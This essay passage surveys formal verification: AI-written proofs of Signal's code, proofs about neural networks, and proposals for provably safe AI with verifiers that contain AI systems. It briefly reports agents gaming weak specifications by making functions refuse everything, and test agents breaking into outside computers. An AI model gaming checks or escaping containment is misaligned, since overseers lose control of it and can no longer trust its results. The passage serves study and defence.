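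Other projects report larger savings. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes moving CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks using many agents in parallel. That is easier than writing the first proof, because Leroy's team had already designed the compiler and worked out how to prove it correct. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, and some of the programs that run on it. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he directed agents for five weeks to produce application code, a verified compiler and a processor design. No person reviewed the proofs, and Hickey is reporting on his own project.

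### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified core parts of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The work took four weeks. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol, with or without AI.

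The proofs are about libsignal, Signal's own library, after compilation for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. Like Amazon's proofs about assembly code, they therefore don't depend on the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the team worked:

1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program.
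2. People and agents together turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million showing that the machine code matched it.
4. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to check.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys, so that a thief who copies the current keys from a phone can't read earlier messages and, once locked out, can't read future ones. According to Libnanews' *Signal* (2026), the theorems establish confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of break-in.

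Libnanews also reports that people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. At a thousand lines a day, someone could read those in 26 days, whereas the full 6.5 million lines would take nearly 18 years. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to get right, and it is more than five times the length of seL4's specification.

The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic routines work. A missed carry in Curve25519, for example, could break the encryption without contradicting any theorem. Sun, Fong and colleagues used AI to help verify a Curve25519 library that Signal uses, which reduces this risk, but their proof is separate and has its own assumptions. The theorems also don't cover the rest of the app, so a tampered version of Signal could decrypt a message correctly and then send a copy to someone else.

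To test the system, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that the altered version was insecure in both cases. This is better evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might mean only that the agents hadn't found a proof. But two known bugs are a small sample, and catching them doesn't show that the specifications would expose every unknown bug.

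Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers found no new flaws in the parts they examined. They had a head start because Signal had already supported formal verification of smaller parts of the code. In April 2026, Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation had also launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app.

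Tom's Hardware contrasts the four weeks for Signal with twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but the latter two figures are person-years, not calendar years. AlphaProof Code still looks much faster, because even if fifty people had worked on Signal full time, four weeks would come to about four person-years. This comparison leaves out the cost of computing, which Google would not disclose, and the earlier work on Signal and Lean.

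### Deciding what to prove

The Signal team spent most of its effort on specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," the researchers write, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

Agents also make a weak specification more dangerous. A programmer asked to prove that read_file never returns another user's file would be unlikely to make the function refuse every request. An agent rewarded only for a successful proof might do that, and the proof checker would accept the proof because the function meets the specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as for correct software.

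In that work, the researchers prevented agents from changing the specifications and did not accept an automatic solver's answers without checking them. Agents built verified checkers for the certificates that solvers produce to justify their answers, so users of Verus, a verification tool for Rust, no longer had to trust the solver Z3 for the code in the experiment. The software that protects the specifications is still ordinary code, however, and the researchers call it the weaker link.

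A specification can also be too narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) considers a library that lets programs open, read and close a resource. Developers often already have a short test program that does each of these once. An agent could easily prove this sequence safe, but the proof would not cover a program that reads twice. *Pre-QED* proposes specifying everything a well-behaved program may do with the library, and proving the library safe for all such programs.

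Some properties take much less thought to specify because they mean the same thing in every program. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash when their inputs stay within stated limits. They didn't need an expert on each library to define a crash. But a read_file function that gave every file to the wrong user would pass such a check as long as it didn't crash.

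Agents can write more ambitious specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, decide what to prove and then prove it, with almost no human labour. They produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Finding bugs is useful whoever chose the theorems, but the theorems are weak evidence that the autopilot is safe until somebody has checked what they state. Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on AlphaProof Code, opposes letting AI both decide what to prove and prove it. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, he compares this to letting the AI sit an exam that it wrote itself.

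### Will verification become ordinary?

Several people working on these tools expect AI to change this. *Pre-QED* aims to make verifying an open-source library as routine as fuzzing it. Hickey argues that proof is now essential to productivity because one person can't review everything a group of agents writes. Theorem's *lf-lean* similarly predicts that verification may scale better than human review as AI writes more code, though Theorem has an obvious interest in that outcome. Chaudhuri is more cautious and says there is a long way to go before the approach can cover all the world's software.

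Proofs tend to grow with the square of the specification's size, which is one reason for caution. If this holds for AI-written proofs, even a hundredfold cut in the cost of each line of proof would let the same budget cover a specification only ten times as large. Proofs in Lean can still grow quickly. As the C code of the verified program engine in *SafeJIT* (2026) grew by about half, from 4,400 lines to 6,500, its proofs grew from 194,000 lines to 485,000.

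The Signal project suggests that the length of a proof may be less of an obstacle than it was. Its 6.5 million lines are about forty times as many as people wrote by hand for seL4 in 2009, although machine-written Lean is probably more repetitive than Isabelle written by experts. If agents can produce proofs on this scale cheaply, the limit will be how fast people can write and review specifications.

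Proofs also need upkeep. *please measure verification burden* distinguishes proofs that take developers' work only once from proofs that need continuing work, and warns against plans that assume verification takes little effort. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes a somewhat encouraging case, in which proofs about new Signal code run automatically and flag any change that breaks them. Signal's engineers can maintain these proofs as part of their normal work, but the proofs cover only the core of the new code.

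A proof about machine code is harder to maintain, because even a new compiler version can change the instructions. Agents could rewrite the proof after each change, but that would cost money. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) still lists proof reuse across design changes as an open problem, and suggests a shared library of proof components so that models don't have to reconstruct the same arguments each time.

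Proofs that nobody has read are riskier to maintain, even if the proof checker's logical kernel is sound. If an agent fails to repair a proof of several million lines, the developers may have no idea how it worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to make proofs easier to understand by training AutoReal-Prover to explain each step in English. Isabelle checks the proof but not the explanation, so the explanation may be wrong.

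### Cheaper attacks

Companies also have more reason to want proofs because AI can help attackers find and exploit bugs. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, cited the growth of AI-driven threats as a reason to welcome the verification, according to ETV Bharat. DeepMind's researchers hope to extend the method to medical devices and power grids.

This could change a company's decision. In the Jeep example, the proof was worth buying only if it had at least a 3.1% chance of preventing the recall. If AI-assisted hackers raised that chance from 1% to 5%, the proof would be worth buying at full price. If the price fell to a fifth, it would be worth buying even at 1%.

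Defenders can use the same AI to find bugs without proving anything, as Anthropic did in seL4's unverified code. For software that changes every week, finding and fixing bugs quickly may still be a better use of money than proving the code correct.

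## What can be proved about a neural network?

The proofs described so far are about software that people or AI agents wrote for a purpose. An AI system contains some code of that kind, and the usual methods could verify it. But the system's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. Training adjusts these until the outputs fit a large set of examples, without anyone deciding what each parameter is for.

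The seL4 proof relied heavily on statements about the kernel's parts. For example, the seL4 team knew that the pointers starting at "head" should lead to the threads waiting to run, so it could state that as an invariant and prove it. A neural network comes with no such statements about its parts. Its overall purpose is also hard to specify. Nobody has managed to define in logic which arrangements of pixels show a cat, whereas an engineer can write down what read_file must never do.

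### Small changes to one input

The property that researchers prove most often avoids this problem. Local robustness means that no change to a particular input, up to a set size, alters the network's answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define it roughly like this:

```
A network is δ-locally robust at input x if it gives x′ the same label as x
for every x′ in which no number differs from the one in x by more than δ.
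```

For a picture, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels, and a common choice for δ is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The property matters because tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it.

A small colour picture of a cat, 32 by 32 pixels, has 3,072 brightness values. If each can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible pictures has 1,466 digits. A proof can show that a network gives all of them the same label, which testing could never do, but the proof doesn't apply to another photograph of the same cat. A network that called every picture a cat would also be perfectly robust, just as a read_file that refused everybody satisfied its specification.

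### A proof by hand

Many networks are built from weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)
```

Suppose y is the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". Proving that the network never scores "dog" higher than "cat" means proving that y is never negative.

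The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value that each part can take:

```
x1 + x2     0 to 2       so ReLU(x1 + x2) is 0 to 2
x1 − x2    −1 to 1       so ReLU(x1 − x2) is 0 to 1
y          lowest 0 − 1 = −1, highest 2 − 0 = 2
```

The range −1 to 2 is correct but too wide to prove the sign of y. The output y cannot reach −1, because that would require the first ReLU to be 0, which requires x1 = 0, and the second to be 1, which requires x1 = 1. Interval arithmetic still includes −1 because it bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on x1.

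Splitting the problem by the sign of x1 − x2 solves it:

- If x1 ≥ x2, both ReLUs leave their inputs alone, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.
- If x1 < x2, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.

The algebra in the first case is essential. Even after splitting the problem, using intervals alone would give −1 to 2 there, because the x1 terms would never cancel.

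Only one ReLU had to be split into cases here, since x1 + x2 can't be negative. With n undecided ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ cases, so 300 of them could mean more cases than atoms in the observable universe. Proofs about ordinary software grow much more slowly, roughly with the square of the specification's size.

Katz and colleagues showed that probably no verifier can be fast on every network. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. ReLUs can therefore express "p or q or r", and a network can encode any logic puzzle made of such conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

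Practical tools try to split as little as possible. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the leading approach, which replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the example, ReLU(x1 − x2) is never more than (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Subtracting that from x1 + x2 shows that y is at least −0.5. This bound is better than −1 but still not enough, so the tool would split and try again on each half. Combining bounds and splits in this way is called branch and bound.

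### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

By 2017, special-purpose verifiers had handled networks with at most 10 to 20 hidden nodes, the units between input and output. Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on 45 networks, each with 300 hidden nodes of a type called ReLU. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft. Together they took up less than 3 megabytes, and they were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

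Reluplex first treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate unknowns and repairs any mismatch between them. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

These networks suited verification because each had only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, so engineers could describe a whole region of dangerous situations with a few inequalities. Reluplex proved for 42 networks that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a different property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

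The tool also found a case where one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to fix this by retraining the network. Thirty-five networks failed another requirement, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The fault was in the requirement, as it was with the helicopter's control levels in HACMS.

Local robustness became much harder to prove as the permitted change to the input, δ, grew. At one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

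### How large the networks are now

An annual competition measures progress since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. Eleven entered in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the 2026 problems:

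| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Every point in a given region gets the same label | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in given situations | 116 seconds |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, δ = 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 seconds |
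| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in anything from one pixel to the whole picture | 20 minutes on average |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. This rate may not hold for real networks, because the entrants voted on which problems to include and the winning team had proposed at least seven of the 24 problem sets.

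Language models are much larger. Even AutoReal-Prover, the small model that wrote seL4 proofs, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 90,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

VGG-16 also makes the tools look more capable than they are, because changing one pixel leaves far fewer possibilities to check than changing all of them. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which are also transformers. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. These networks pick the correct label out of ten for only about 60% of pictures.

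*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the numbers that represent text inside GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, can alter the next word it predicts. The changes, at 0.002, are much too small to turn one word into another. The method certified 20 of 50 samples. This falls short of proof because the method's estimate of the possible error includes a safety factor that the researchers checked only by sampling. They had raised it from 1.5 to 2 after the smaller value let false results through.

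Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, because the leading tools usually need a network's parameters, and the tables they use to calculate bounds, to fit on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the parameters over two processors and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on some networks without changing the results. Splitting the calculation itself halved memory use, but they had to use interval arithmetic for part of the calculation. On a network with six layers of 256 nodes, this shifted the bounds by more than 700, making them useless.

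### Accuracy against provability

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then make more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained in this way, with up to 1,000 seconds for each picture. "Certified" means that the network labels the picture correctly and the tool has proved it robust there:

| Pictures and permitted change | Correct | Certified | Ran out of time |
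|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so even the best of these networks loses a lot of accuracy. The wider network was slightly more accurate than the first but had a lower certified score, partly because the tool left more proofs unfinished. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, its certified score would have been about 75%.

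Local robustness also falls far short of what people usually mean by safe behaviour. The competition's sentence filter comes closest. One version is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each example question, its designers generated rewordings, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. A proof then covers every point in the box. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it, and the model that produces the numbers is unverified.

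### Can anyone trust the verifier?

Unlike Isabelle, these tools don't usually check their results with a small logical kernel, so a bug in one can produce a false proof. In 2026 the organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

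A tool can score zero and still have given false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some problem sets contain hidden counterexamples to test whether tools give false proofs.

Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while a real network rounds after each calculation, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. This can change the network's answer for an input close to the boundary between two labels. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

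### Proving something about every input

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove global robustness, meaning that similar inputs always give similar outputs, but succeeded only on small networks. The global proof is harder because it requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search can't be limited to a small region. The 2026 competition included some claims about every state of a simple control system, but those networks had at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

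A different approach is to work out how a trained network does its job and use that understanding to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on single-layer transformers that have to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They aimed to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

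The simplest proof runs the model on every input. To find a shorter one, the researchers examined the model's parameters and found that it gives each number a weight and mostly copies the number with the largest weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 30.

One proof uses the model's structure to check far fewer inputs. In the input 5, 12, 40, 30, for example, the largest number is 40, and the last number, 30, has a special role in the calculation. The proof checks inputs made only from 40, 30 and 5, then inputs made only from 40, 30 and 12. If the model is right about these by a safe margin, whatever the order of the earlier numbers, it must also be right about the original input. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations to check.

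Other proofs use more of the explanation and are shorter still, but they guarantee less. These are averages over 151 trained models:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximate, and the proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten parts of a model each add an unexplained error between −1 and 1. In practice the errors would mostly cancel out, but unless we know why, a proof must allow for a total error of 10. Gross and colleagues identify this buildup of errors as a key obstacle.

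Even a good accuracy guarantee may not be enough for safety. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still do anything on the remaining 4.7% of inputs, and an attacker could choose one of those.

Later researchers extended compact proofs to models that had learned other small mathematical tasks, but they had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores automating this with crosscoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The proof could deal with the features separately if each node responded to only one at a time, but on average the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total at a node. Training the crosscoder differently raised this share to 60% with almost no loss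 of accuracy in its description of the model. The method gave meaningful bounds within individual layers, but across all the layers together the errors grew so large that the proof guaranteed nothing about the model's performance.

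## What do proposals for provably safe AI require, and can they get it?

Proofs about neural networks cover only small networks or narrow properties, so the best-known proposals for provably safe AI try to avoid relying on them. They instead require a proof about the network's output, such as a program, a plan or a single command. CompCert handles register allocation in much the same way, using a proved checker to check the output of an unproved allocator.

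### Machines that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the best way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. However clever such a system becomes, it can't prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and methods, as they do now.
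2. AI systems rewrite these as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s.
3. Powerful computers everywhere check a program's proof before running it.

Drones and DNA synthesisers would contain similar checkers. Suppose a terrorist tried to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Under the plan, the design program would not release the design, the synthesiser would not make the DNA and the drones would not take off, because none of these actions would have a proof of safety.

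People would need to understand the specifications and the proof checker, but not the proofs. One existing checker for general mathematics has only 300 lines of Python. The 2026 bugs in Lean show that a checker needs special care when whoever writes the proof may be trying to cheat, and in these proposals that might be a hostile AI.

The second step is the most speculative. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs generally won't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They don't expect to lose performance, because they think a network's advantage is in learning, and another program can carry out what it has learned. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same job. His group then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy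 example. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike recognising a cat.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a safe system might have a proof that nobody has found, or one too long for any computer to write down, so the lack of a known proof is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the system is flawed.

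### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods, most of which keep the neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. Every method in the family has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
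- A verifier checks that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model is necessary because the same output can be harmless or deadly depending on the situation. An instruction to open a valve is safe only if nothing dangerous is behind the valve. The guarantee may be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a simulator that nobody can interpret to one derived formally from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. They argue that testing alone can't provide strong guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways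 around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### A power-grid controller

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, suggests combining an AI controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and lists energy among the possible uses. A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work on a power grid. The grid should run at 50 hertz, or cycles per second, and its frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply.

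```
World model (each second):
    next frequency = frequency + correction + disturbance
    correction is between −0.3 and 0.3
    disturbance is between −0.1 and 0.1

Specification:
    frequency always stays between 49.5 and 50.5

Verifier:
    accept a correction if frequency + correction
    is between 49.6 and 50.4; otherwise use the backup

Backup:
    move the frequency towards 50, by at most 0.3
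```

If the verifier accepts a correction, the disturbance can move the frequency by at most another 0.1, so the frequency stays in range. If the verifier rejects it, the backup brings the frequency to between 49.8 and 50.2 before the disturbance acts. The specification is therefore an invariant.

Suppose the frequency is 49.7 and the network proposes lowering it by 0.2. That would give 49.5, so the verifier rejects the proposal. The backup instead raises the frequency by 0.3, to 50.0, and after the disturbance it is between 49.9 and 50.1.

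The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would hold even if the network had a trillion parameters or were actively trying to cause a blackout. But a real grid has many generators and power lines, and a correction that is safe at one point may overload another, so the verifier's rule may be far too complicated to write by hand. Ammann proposes training a neural network to supply a certificate, such as a score for every state of the grid. If no step can raise the score, and every unsafe state scores higher than the starting state, the grid can never become unsafe. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, but it still requires proving something about the network that supplies it, so the certificate would have to be fairly small.

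### What the proposals take from seL4 and HACMS

Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 as an example of what people can verify "with gargantuan effort", and conclude that AI must do such work quickly and at scale. Ammann cites HACMS, including seL4's performance against the red team, as evidence that verified components can withstand attack "in principle". She concludes that the remaining problem is how fast proof work grows with system size, which AI could change. CompCert appears only in her reading list. Dalrymple and colleagues cite none of the three, but they also hope that AI will take over most of the proof work.

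AI-written proofs have since made the conclusion about cost look reasonable. But seL4 and HACMS offer less support for the other two parts of the scheme. The seL4 team specified a kernel it had designed itself, HACMS worked best on how an aircraft's components were connected, and neither project had to define harm in the wider world.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and ARIA's chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who helped run HACMS.

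One aim of the programme was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Another was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that would check the AI's outputs, as the grid's verifier does. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, thought timely international agreement was less likely and had turned to making society more resilient.

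ARIA had also earmarked £18 million for training specialised AI models. According to ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders thought they would probably select no team for this work, because they expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon. They moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. That round had depended partly on the possibility that developers would keep high-risk AI closed, but they made it openly available.

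ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the chains mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. This is useful preparation, but it falls far short of an AI controller running a supply chain under a guarantee.

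### Can anyone specify harm?

The grid's specification covers only frequency. A controller that kept the frequency up by cutting off a hospital would satisfy it. Engineers could add a list of hospitals, but the list would miss people who use ventilators at home.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more general definition, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. If the default is an uninterrupted supply, cutting off a ventilator counts as harm whenever the controller had a better option. But someone has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that doing this for a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

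They reply that most approaches to AI safety also have to state what a system should aim for, and that AI can help to draft and criticise specifications. That is fair, but the proposals promise more than other approaches do, and a guarantee protects only against what it defines as harm.

Proofs are especially difficult in biology. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that scientists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does, so they can't prove how a new molecule will affect the body. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an easier goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, but it wouldn't stop someone who designed a pathogen that isn't on the list.

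### When the world model is wrong

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove what will happen. Suppose two power stations fail at once and the grid's frequency drops by 0.4 Hz in a second. It could fall to 49.2 Hz, well outside the permitted range. A proof that the frequency would stay within that range could contain no mistake, but its assumption about disturbances would be false.

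Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is one in a hundred million per second, the grid's guarantee has at least a 99.9% chance of holding for a day, but the bound falls to 73% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest guarantees for short periods, which operators would have to renew, and a monitor that switches to a backup when observations contradict the model. In the example, though, the monitor would detect the failed power stations only after the frequency had dropped. Estimating ε also requires evidence about rare events, which is hard to get from testing.

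An older version of this objection concerns physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This is a good answer to Goertzel but not to Dickson, because a grid is much more likely to fail because nobody modelled a falling tree than because of a discovery in physics.

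### Measurements and people

Dickson argues that even a system with perfect rules would rarely have accurate enough data about current conditions. In the grid example, if the frequency meter can be wrong by 0.1, the verifier can still keep the grid safe by accepting only corrections that bring the reading to between 49.7 and 50.3. If the meter can be wrong by more than 0.4, no safe range is left, so the proof fails. Engineers can measure a grid's frequency quite accurately, but they have no comparable instrument for a patient's whole body or the mood of a crowd.

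People are also hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. The seL4 proof similarly covers whatever user programs do. But the verifier can approve fewer actions as the list grows. For example, a household robot that had to be safe whatever its owner did might be prevented from moving at all.

Omohundro answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, even though, as critics often point out, no method can verify every possible program. He also pointed to a forecast that AI would match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but that doesn't make a meter more accurate or complete the rules of biology. Another commenter, who strongly supported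 proof-carrying code, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. Young reports a proof from ongoing work that even simple forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so probably no method can solve every case quickly. Omohundro's reply works better here, because designers can avoid the hardest cases. The grid's verifier, for example, needs only an addition and two comparisons.

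### Who has to use the verifier

A verifier gives no protection if its owner turns it off or a competitor never installs one. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that requires makers of powerful hardware to build in the checks. Chips would erase their cryptographic keys if they detected tampering. Other proven rules, such as voting procedures, would control who could change the specifications. Tegmark also argues in his talk that AGI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal.

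Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them worldwide. They argue that proofs could make agreement easier because rivals can check a proof without trusting each other, much as inspections help countries agree on nuclear treaties. Ammann's change of plan suggests that governments and companies can't count on such an agreement in time. Even a worldwide system of checks would have to deal with stolen credentials, which the HACMS aircraft had no defence against.

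### Proving the ordinary software around an AI system

Limits on which files, programs and networks an AI system can reach are much easier to specify than harm. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with computer security, and say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is optimistic, given how much specification Signal's verification needed.

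Suppose an AI agent runs in a virtual machine on seL4. It has only the capabilities to use its own memory and to send messages to a gateway, a small program that can contact a few approved websites. Under the kernel's integrity theorem, the agent can't write to any other program's memory, whatever code it runs. HACMS confined the helicopter's camera software in the same way, and the proof holds whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

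The same approach could help protect a model's weights (its parameters). Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A rule that only one program may read the weights governs memory access, which is the kind of property seL4's proofs already cover. The gateway could also limit how much data leaves the system. A trillion parameters stored in one byte each occupy about 1,000 gigabytes, so at a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy them.

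Hardware is a bigger problem. AI models usually run on graphics processors, which can write directly to memory, so a faulty driver could bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts that access. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses such as Rowhammer. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover the chips too, and they want chips to stop working unless a regulator keeps sending them digital tokens. But they list the mathematical framework for such hardware among the unsolved problems.

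In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computers. Anthropic said that its tests, in which models breached three organisations, had been misconfigured. If the configuration gave the agents a route to the internet, a verified isolation layer would not have prevented those breaches, because it would have allowed the connections that the configuration permitted. Such a layer could help when an agent escapes through a bug in the isolation software.

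Engineers could reduce the risk of a bad configuration by writing a simple rule, such as "no test agent can reach the public internet", and checking every configuration against it before a test starts. HACMS used Resolute this way to find a path that bypassed Decrypt. The check would still depend on someone writing the right rule and including every connection in the model of the system. It also wouldn't stop an agent from doing damage through a channel it was allowed to use, for example by persuading a user to run a harmful program on another computer.
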